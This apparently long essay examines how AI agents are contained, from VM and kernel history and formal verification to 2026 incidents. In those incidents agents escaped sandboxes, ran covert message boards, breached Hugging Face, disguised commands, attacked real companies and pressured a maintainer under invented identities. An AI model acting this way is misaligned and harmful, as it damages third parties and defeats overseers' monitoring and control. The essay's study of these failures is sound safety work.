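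Claude Code relies on a process sandbox, bubblewrap on Linux or Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac. This arrangement is the fastest of the three and depends most on the user's judgment.

Claude Cowork has a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. At first the harness also ran inside it, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't report what was wrong. So Anthropic moved the harness out and kept only code execution inside. It says this made little difference to security because the code is still confined. Anthropic also moved out the locally installed connectors that link the agent to other programs, since some of them had to reach databases on the host anyway. These connectors are now trusted like any other software the user installs. Both moves had sensible reasons, as the exceptions in Multics did, but both put more code outside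 the virtual machine.

Anthropic found that gVisor, the hypervisors and Linux's system call filter were all dependable, while the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. It concluded that the weakest layer is usually the one you built yourself, because attackers have had years to test the others. That is plausible, and a good reason not to write a new hypervisor, but the example doesn't support it very well. A well-tested proxy with the same list of approved domains would have let Cowork's files out too. VENOM also shows that code can be old and widely used without anyone having looked at it closely.

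Isolating an agent in a virtual machine can also make it harder to monitor. Many companies that tried Cowork install software on employees' computers to detect break-ins, but it couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Claude ran. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A company may have to choose between an agent that can do less damage and one that it can watch more closely, unless the developer builds monitoring into the virtual machine from the start.

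### Did virtual machines hold in 2026?

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that an off-the-shelf virtual machine with fully updated software did not hold GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model built for security work. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted this finding in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026). The result comes from one tester's machine, but it was the kind the tester would normally have used as a sandbox. Trail of Bits added that even running a virtual machine with a display gives an agent more to attack.

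Firecracker did better. According to a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's post, the model froze the host but did not escape, though it might have with more time. One test can't establish that Firecracker is safe, but its design would lead one to expect this difference.

Anthropic's experience looks more reassuring at first. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, reports that automated monitors reviewed transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox. They did find that models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside. In the incidents Anthropic had reported in July, an outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out. In the Cowork case,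 too, the virtual machine held, and the files left by an approved route.

OpenAI, however, disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox by using an unknown flaw. Beardslee's *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream* reports that the first part to fail was a proxy that supplied software packages. Like an emulated device, the proxy was meant to let something useful through the boundary.

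These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Trail of Bits told a model to escape and let it work for hours. In most of Anthropic's evaluations, the models had another task, and escaping could at most have helped them complete it. An ordinary virtual machine may therefore be enough to contain an agent that makes careless mistakes, but not a skilled one that is trying to get out, either on its own initiative or because an attacker has hijacked it. Anthropic evidently wasn't very reassured by its own record, since it moved its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations to stronger isolation.

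### When finding flaws becomes cheap

Karger and Schell needed weeks of skilled work to attack Multics. Many systems used to be safe mainly because nobody skilled had a reason to spend that long on them. In March 2026, researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which leading models reliably escaped from containers that had too much access to the host. Each attempt cost about a dollar. Those containers were easy targets, but at that price an attacker can afford to try every target and fail most of the time.

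Slow updates are also more dangerous when attacks take little effort. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and a model can study it before most people have installed it. Linux's developers had already fixed all the kernel flaws that froze the host in the Firecracker test, but the host didn't have the fixes yet.

Defenders can use the same models, and the company that trains a model can use it before anyone else. Anthropic now has unreleased models attack the virtualization software it relies on, so that it can fix the flaws they find. It also asks outside evaluators to have a model try to escape from their sandbox before testing it, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

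An invented example shows how much defenders could gain by searching for flaws before attackers do. Suppose a hypervisor has 20 exploitable flaws, and one run of a model has a 30% chance of finding any particular flaw. If the defenders run the model ten times and repair everything it finds, each flaw has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of surviving. On average 0.6 flaws remain, and an attacker who then runs the same model once will probably find nothing. If the hypervisor has 200 flaws, between five and six remain on average, and the attacker will probably find at least one. Small programs such as Firecracker therefore gain the most from such a search.

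The example understates the defenders' difficulty in one respect, because real flaws are not equally hard to find. The flaws that remain after the search will tend to be the ones this model is bad at finding, and a newer model may find them at once. Defenders would have to repeat the search with each new model before attackers get it, and then install the repairs on every affected machine. A large cloud company can repair its own computers within days. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop has to wait for the distributor's update and remember to install it.

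Code only has to be removed once. One of the flaws in the Trail of Bits test was in a QEMU feature that, according to its maintainer Paolo Bonzini, only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed and that should be retired. Retiring it would remove the known flaw and any others in the same code, including those that only a future model could find.

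## Can isolation be proved correct, and what does a proof leave out?

Researchers can prove that a small kernel keeps programs isolated from each other. A team in Australia did this for the seL4 kernel in stages, starting in 2009. A proof covers every possible input, which testing can't do. But it applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and it shows only that the code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. In 2026 AI models made such proofs much easier to produce, so the specification is now the part most likely to be wrong.

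### The security kernel and Project Guardian

Ring 0 of Multics was too large to check, so Roger Schell proposed moving everything that security depends on into one small part, the security kernel, and verifying that part. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the rest of the operating system would then gain only what the kernel already allowed the flawed code to do.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how Schell set up Project Guardian to rebuild Multics around such a kernel. Honeywell, MIT and MITRE did the work, with money from the Air Force, Honeywell and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. MIT's researchers eventually estimated that Multics could do without about half of its privileged code, which would still have left some 26,000 lines.

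In August 1976 the Air Force ordered the work to stop. Karger and Schell recall that the project was going well, had support from users in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and was cheap by military standards. Lipner writes that headquarters never fully supported the funding because some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. Neither account mentions a technical obstacle, but the project ended early in the design phase, before many could have arisen. Honeywell kept one piece of the project, a small secure computer it had been building to handle communications for Multics, and turned it into a separate system called SCOMP, which earned the first A1 rating.

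### Digital's hypervisor

Digital Equipment Corporation also aimed for A1 with its VAX security kernel (later known as VAX/SVS), the hypervisor that used fuzzy time. To run its customers' programs on a conventional security kernel, Digital would have needed software that imitated VMS, the operating system they used. Its engineers expected this software to cost about as much as VMS itself, and to need changing whenever VMS changed. They built a hypervisor instead because it has to imitate only the processor, which is simpler than VMS and seldom changes.

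*A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, described the design in 1990. The VAX failed Popek and Goldberg's condition, so Digital altered the processor's microcode to make the sensitive instructions trap. VMS also used all four of the VAX's protection rings, but the hypervisor needed the most privileged one. The engineers therefore ran the guest's two most privileged rings together in the second real ring. This did not weaken VMS's security, because VMS already let any program in its second ring move to the first.

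They also avoided emulating devices. Flaws in device emulation later became a common means of escaping virtual machines. Each guest instead used a new driver that left its request in memory and made a single call to the kernel. The kernel was evidently usable, because on a typical day about 40 engineers and managers did their ordinary work in virtual machines on it while they were developing it.

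Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner attributes this to an insufficient market, and Karger and colleagues had already described the market for A1 systems as limited. Lipner's figures add up to 76 Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting new versions of the same product. Only four were at A1, and 60 were at C2 or B1. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for PCs, then gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

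Digital's proofs covered a formal description of the kernel's design, so they could not rule out mistakes made when programmers turned that design into code. An A1 rating would not have required a proof about the code. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a higher class, A2, which required verification of the source code, but the final version reduced it to a speculative section on what might come after A1.

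### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 achieved roughly what A2 would have required. It is a microkernel, which manages memory, processor time and messages between processes, and leaves files, networks and most device drivers to ordinary processes. Those processes reach everything through object capabilities. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of proof that took 20 person-years.

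The proof shows that the kernel's C code can behave only in ways the specification allows. The specification describes the result of each call to the kernel, but not how the kernel produces it. If the specification never lets Ben's process change Ann's memory without a capability for that memory, then the code never does either.

A kernel can meet its specification and still leak data. For example, the specification may let the kernel pick either of two free blocks of memory. Code that based the choice on Ann's secret would meet the specification, but the choice could signal information about the secret to Ben. The seL4 team had to remove such choices from the specification before it could prove that one process's data does not reach another process.

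All of this depends on assumptions about things outside the proof.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor works as its manual describes | On one Multics processor, an instruction could skip a permission check |
| The start-up code sets up memory correctly | A mistake could give a process the wrong access before the kernel makes its first check |
| Short pieces of assembly code are correct | The main proof covers only the C code |
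| Devices write only where they should | A disk controller can write to memory without going through the processor's checks |

The proof against leaks also leaves out timing. It rules out signals sent through memory and the kernel's own data, but not signals sent by varying how long an operation takes. In 2018 seL4's developers had to add a defense against Meltdown on Intel processors, although nobody had found an error in the proof.

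Verifying 8,700 lines in twenty person-years is a rate of 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take about 115 person-years, and two million lines of Linux would take about 4,600. Larger programs are probably harder to verify per line, so the real figures would be higher.

### Trap doors

Someone who helps to write or distribute a kernel can plant a trap door in it. To show that this was practical, Karger and Schell put one into the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon without noticing. It was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

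Karger and Schell had made an earlier trap door respond only to a secret key. If such a key has 64 bits, a trillion random tests have about a one in 18 million chance of hitting it. Testing works well for flaws that many inputs can trigger, but whoever writes a trap door can choose how rare the trigger is. A proof that the code does only what its specification allows covers every input, including the secret key. Such a proof would be impossible for code with a trap door, unless the specification allowed the trap door too.

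A proof about source code can still miss a trap door that the compiler adds. Karger and Schell described this possibility in their 1974 report. Ken Thompson, who had written the first Unix, later built such a trap door and explained it in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It works like this:

1. The attacker adds two hidden functions to the compiler's source code. When the compiler translates the login program, it inserts a secret password. When it translates its own source code, it inserts both hidden functions again.
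2. The attacker compiles this version and installs it.
3. The attacker restores the original source code, so no trace remains for a reader to find.
4. Anyone who uses the installed compiler to rebuild the compiler from the clean source gets another one with the same hidden functions.

The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the Multics source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system, but recompiling doesn't help if the compiler itself is compromised. Thompson credited the idea of a compromised compiler to an "unknown Air Force document", which was Karger and Schell's report. They supplied a new copy, and Thompson corrected the reference in a reprint.

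One remedy is to prove properties of the machine code itself, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. This used to be even more laborious than verifying source code.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company.

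The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Developers had already written a small test program for each part of a library they wanted to fuzz. These tests became the specifications, and Claude had to prove that no input could make them fail.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could not have established this, because even a 16-byte input has more than 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try.

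OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof for the proof checker Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

These results matter for containment because attackers often get in through libraries that read untrusted files. But the proofs are much narrower than seL4's. They cover only the parts of each library that a test uses, and most show that a program doesn't fail without showing that its answer is right, so an image decoder that turned every photograph black could pass. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

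The proofs also assume models of Linux and a RISC-V processor, but most servers and PCs have x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process. AI models and human experts worked on the proof together. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

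### Was cost the real objection?

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change the economics of verification, and it did so within a year. Cheap proofs remove the main obstacle to extending seL4's approach to larger programs. They should also make proofs easier to maintain, since any change to the code may break part of a proof.

It is less clear that they would have saved the earlier projects. Project Guardian was inexpensive and lost its funding anyway. A product that takes a quarter more labor to build, as one high-assurance project did, can still sell if enough people want it, but Digital concluded that too few did. Buyers also had little evidence that a rating would protect them. Lipner notes that by the late 1990s, evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others, though most had ratings that required no proofs.

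Demand for proofs has probably changed more than anything else. Anthropic argues that the usual defenses are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. A company whose software faces thousands of cheap, skilled attacks has a much stronger reason to want a proof than Digital's customers had in 1990.

### Trusting the checker instead of the prover

Kleppmann argues that nobody needs to read the 180 million lines of proof that a language model wrote, because a small program can check them. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The program checks every step and rejects the proof if one is invalid, whoever wrote it. If the model makes something up, the proof fails the check and the model has to try again.

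A proof checker therefore resembles a security kernel. The prover can be enormous, unreliable or even hostile, as long as every proof has to pass through a small checker that people have examined carefully. The checker may have a bug that a capable model might find, but adding a second checker written by other people would reduce that risk. The prover can also assume the hard part of a theorem as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem relies on, and somebody should review that list.

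### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The checker cannot test whether the theorem is the one people needed. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification.

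Vempaty and colleagues point out that a condition can be meaningful without such a reference, so 1.9% is not the share of useful proofs. Their own system always requires the reference, yet between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the set of problems. The specification itself can be too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any number that isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 still passes.

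A specification can also cover too few cases. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written code and proofs, describes a model that wrote "less than" where the task needed "at most". The resulting specification excluded some valid inputs, so a proof based on it would have guaranteed nothing about them.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case closer to containment. The head of Claude Code had a model translate Anthropic's software for building agents into Lean, another proof language, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show that the software is correct, because the proofs are about the model's translation and the properties it chose. The 123-library project avoided both problems by working on the compiled code and taking its specifications from existing tests. Tolmach and Klaus work for a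 company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying experts are needed, but their argument holds anyway.

Even a correct kernel specification doesn't determine what people should allow. seL4 enforces whatever capabilities it has handed out, including unwise ones. A perfectly verified hypervisor would still have let Claude Cowork's files out through the approved domain. A proof about the Bell-LaPadula rules did not cover the programs that military systems exempted from them. Such exemptions were hard to avoid, and Lipner cites a military email experiment in which a system based on the rules was almost unusable.

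The hardest case is a model that writes the code, the specification and the proof. It may weaken the specification just to make the proof easier. A model trying to plant a trap door could write it into the specification as well as the code, for example by allowing access to anyone on a list or with a certain key. The code would then match the specification, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

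People can guard against this by writing the specification themselves, or at least reading it. A complete specification takes a lot of work to write or read. seL4's is about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. But the central isolation rule, that one virtual machine can't change another's memory, is short enough for a person to write, and a model could then produce the code and the proof. Somebody would still have to read the definitions the rule relies on, because a model could make the theorem easy to prove by defining "memory" too narrowly.

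## What happened when AI agents crossed their boundaries in 2026?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real organizations unconnected to the tests. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's agents had internet access by mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute gave its agents access deliberately. The agents attacked outsiders while trying to complete their tasks, without being told to. At OpenAI, the worst of the attacks came weeks after staff first saw agents breaking the rules.

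### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work alone. But they could install software from a package service on OpenAI's network, and that service had internet access so that it could fetch packages.

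The trouble began in training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on linked documents it couldn't open. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody had meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out through the package service, failed, and left a file there by accident. On May 12 another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking for it. The next day other agents began finding such notes, and over time the notes became a message board. The agents could leave files on the service without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that allowed it.

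The technical report gives these dates for what followed.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | At about this time, one team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the service | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
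| July 4–6 | Sent so much traffic that the service failed | Took the service offline, repaired it and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Did not yet know |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

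Nearly six weeks passed between the first sighting and the first real response, which came only because the service had broken down. OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. But on June 27 the responders had correctly worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue. One plausible reason is that the run was a hacking test, so they expected to see agents hacking.

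In the July repairs, staff removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could request. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Agents still got back on the internet through a different flaw within about a day of the tests resuming. They also rebuilt the message board by putting messages in directory names.

The repairs could not remove what the main model had already learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that probing of the surrounding systems had increased during the run, and that training had sometimes rewarded this probing.

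An ordinary missing update also contributed to the failure. On July 19, agents noticed that a machine's Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw, and used it to break out of a container and take over the machine. Green points out that the flaw was weeks old and that OpenAI had rebuilt the package service without patching it. The same day, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service, and used it to regain administrator rights.

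OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized its agents were responsible.

### 1,200 agents and an imaginary check

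OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the second message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards turned off.

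ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents had obtained a flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published description of the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check.

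The agents therefore put enormous effort into getting past a check that did not exist. Some tried to alter the programs they were supposed to attack, and others the records of their own actions. They broke into Hugging Face to look for traces of other ExploitGym runs. METR infers that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag.

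The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and took some internal data. They went from one machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

By working together, the agents ran experiments that none would have run alone. Some agents recruited others that had little time left or had already spoiled their own chances to try something risky and report back. These volunteers often crashed or ended their own runs, but the information stayed on the board.

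One agent hesitated before running code on Hugging Face, noting in its reasoning that its instructions didn't cover real outside systems. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization, although the second agent had no authority to give it. This is close to the confused deputy problem, except that no outsider had planted the instruction. A few agents refused to take part, and one rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner under a pretext. But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

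METR's findings have serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out the events of May and the takeover of its own cluster, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the main model. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The basic numbers are probably sound because they come from counting messages and matching them to agents, but the account of motives depends more on what the analysis picked out.

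### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs. All three involved test environments from a partner company, Irregular. Claude's instructions described these environments as simulations with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and neither company noticed until the review.

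In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the made-up company it was supposed to attack, but found a real one with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the company was real but continued anyway.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it was using was not real, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

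Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves when it finds an open connection, since Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had one. The count was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

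In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model's own goals and judgment. By the end of August, it described them as both. It faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and for being willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. It also admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first still forbids access if the connection turns out to be open.

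Claude has also worked around smaller restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

### An open connection on purpose

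The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Two of the actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, and must have come from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

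In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

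AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or even tried to. That is reassuring about the sandbox, but it also means the sandbox did nothing to protect the maintainer. Misconfigured instructions had made some tasks look impossible to complete without crossing boundaries, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to complete the task.

AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of finding out, much faster than OpenAI did. But the activity had begun three days earlier. Nobody was watching the test itself, and staff found out only because general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network.

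### What Siren measures

These incidents show that agents sometimes cross boundaries, but not how often or under what conditions. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) studied this by giving Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something outside each sandbox that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

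According to the Chinese trade press report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren uses 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The item outside the sandbox may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may pressure the agent, for example with urgency, but never permit it to leave. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first, so the agent can't reach anything real.

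Siren distinguishes between reaching outside and using what is there without reasonable grounds to think it is allowed. Mythos 5 used what was there without such grounds in 25.8% of cases, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. The most recent models did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases. Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models did better.

The simplest and most effective single measure that 杨 describes was to explain the sandbox and its limits in the instructions, and to tell the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Models then reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often, and the most recent ones did so in about 2% of cases or fewer. Anthropic then added automated approval of commands and a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested.

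Siren is good for comparing models and safeguards because every model faces the same temptations. It can't measure how often agents leave real sandboxes, since that also depends on how often a real sandbox has a hole with something useful on the other side. If one session in 10,000 had such a hole, and the agent reached outside in a quarter of those sessions, it would happen in one session in 40,000, or 25 times a day at a company that runs a million sessions daily. Nobody knows how common such holes really are. A model that never reaches outside in the test might also still do so occasionally. If each model faced about 1,700 independent scenarios, one with a true rate of one in 570 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no cases.

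Siren can test only the kinds of hole its designers thought of, and a model may behave better if it recognizes a test. Clearer instructions also help only if the model obeys them, so they aren't containment. OpenAI similarly found that its production instructions and harness could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack its systems during ExploitGym. But ExploitGym's own instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around that rule.

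### Five causes, four of them at OpenAI

All the causes in the table have a precedent in older systems.

| Cause | In 2026 | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open | Programmers failed to set the limit that confined callers to gates on some Multics segments |
| Unknown flaw | OpenAI's agents got out through the package service | VENOM lay unnoticed in QEMU's floppy disk controller for about 11 years |
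| Known flaw | OpenAI had not updated a kernel | Multics developers found code that relied on an abandoned rule and left most of it unrepaired |
| Shared resource | Agents turned the package service into a message board | Android libraries passed identity numbers through the shared memory card |
| Ignored alarm | OpenAI's staff let the June run continue | MIT's staff blamed a disk error when testers crashed Multics |

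The message board is the clearest repeat of an old problem. Agents could write directory names using only the permissions they needed to install packages, so stricter permissions for each agent might not have stopped them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which is to minimize what users share, applies directly. A separate package service for each agent would have removed this channel, at some expense. The ignored alarm is worse than the earlier case at MIT, where staff misunderstood what they saw, because OpenAI's responders had largely understood the problem.

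AISI's incident doesn't fit any of the five, because the connection was deliberately open. It resembles Tymshare's decision to let a compiler write to a whole directory when it needed only one file. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but their permission also let them send messages to strangers.

Some contributing causes seem new. Ordinary programs usually stop with an error message when they can't complete a task. In all three organizations' tests, at least some of the agents that went out of bounds had a broken task or a target they couldn't reach, and they looked for another way. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution. A false statement can also weaken a boundary. Claude was told that it had no network connection, which made real companies look like part of a game. The same statement would have no effect on a compiler. Finally, a hole in a training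 environment can do harm even after someone closes it, because the model may have learned to look for others.

### Would ordinary care have been enough?

Poor security practice contributed to these incidents. Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection by testing it before the first run. OpenAI could have updated the kernel, stopped the run in June and switched on the monitors it already had. Several of the break-ins used only basic techniques or succeeded because people had left credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI says that security fundamentals, such as least privilege and isolation, matter as much as ever.

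Others doubt that this is enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI's staff investigated in early July, repaired the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, but agents found a new way out almost immediately.

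The number of agents helps to explain why. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a particular hole, the chance that at least one would find it is about 86%. That agent could then tell the others through a message board. Karger and Schell were two people working part-time, and a hole they were unlikely to find could go undiscovered for years.

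Ordinary care would probably have prevented most of the damage in these cases, but it now requires more than it did. AISI's open connection was common practice among testers. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. The package service was also conventional, and was meant to be safer than letting each sandbox contact the internet itself. OpenAI has since removed it from that research environment. This is an old remedy, but few people would have insisted on it before July.

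The agents' speed is harder to handle with old remedies. Investigating an alert within a day would once have seemed responsive, but the agents spread through Hugging Face in 13 hours. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, and it is working towards automatic shutdown.

Monitoring depends on accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had disguised what a command did. These were small experiments, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the agents had got further than anyone planned for, and Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor was that the programs it watches can't tamper with it.

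## Is an AI agent like a user, a program or an operating system?

An AI agent resembles all three, each in a different part. The account it uses needs the limits and records that companies apply to staff. The commands it runs are best treated as untrusted programs, because kernels have always had to contain programs without knowing what they would do. The harness does much of the work of an operating system but lacks most of its protections. All three comparisons are incomplete, because agents can be copied, can coordinate and can persuade their guards, and because their overseers can retrain, pause, replay and inspect them.

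### What each comparison recommends

A company that treats an agent as a user gives it an account, a role and duties, and watches for abuse. Some companies give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. John Flynn, who is in charge of security at Google DeepMind, expects this approach to fail, according to *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026). In an automated process, it may be unclear which employee the agent is working for, and one agent may do tasks that belong to several roles. It might also need a database for one task and have no legitimate reason to use it minutes later. Flynn therefore wants permissions to depend on the task instead of the role.

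*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model like a process running under a kernel. The software around the model has to withstand any request the model might make, just as a kernel has to withstand any request from a hostile program. But somebody still has to decide which requests to allow.

An AI agent can be compared to an operating system because its harness hands out files, tools and memory, starts other agents and decides what they receive. A designer who takes this view will want a sandbox around the agent and also protections inside it that stop one tool from interfering with another.

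### Two studies of agents as operating systems

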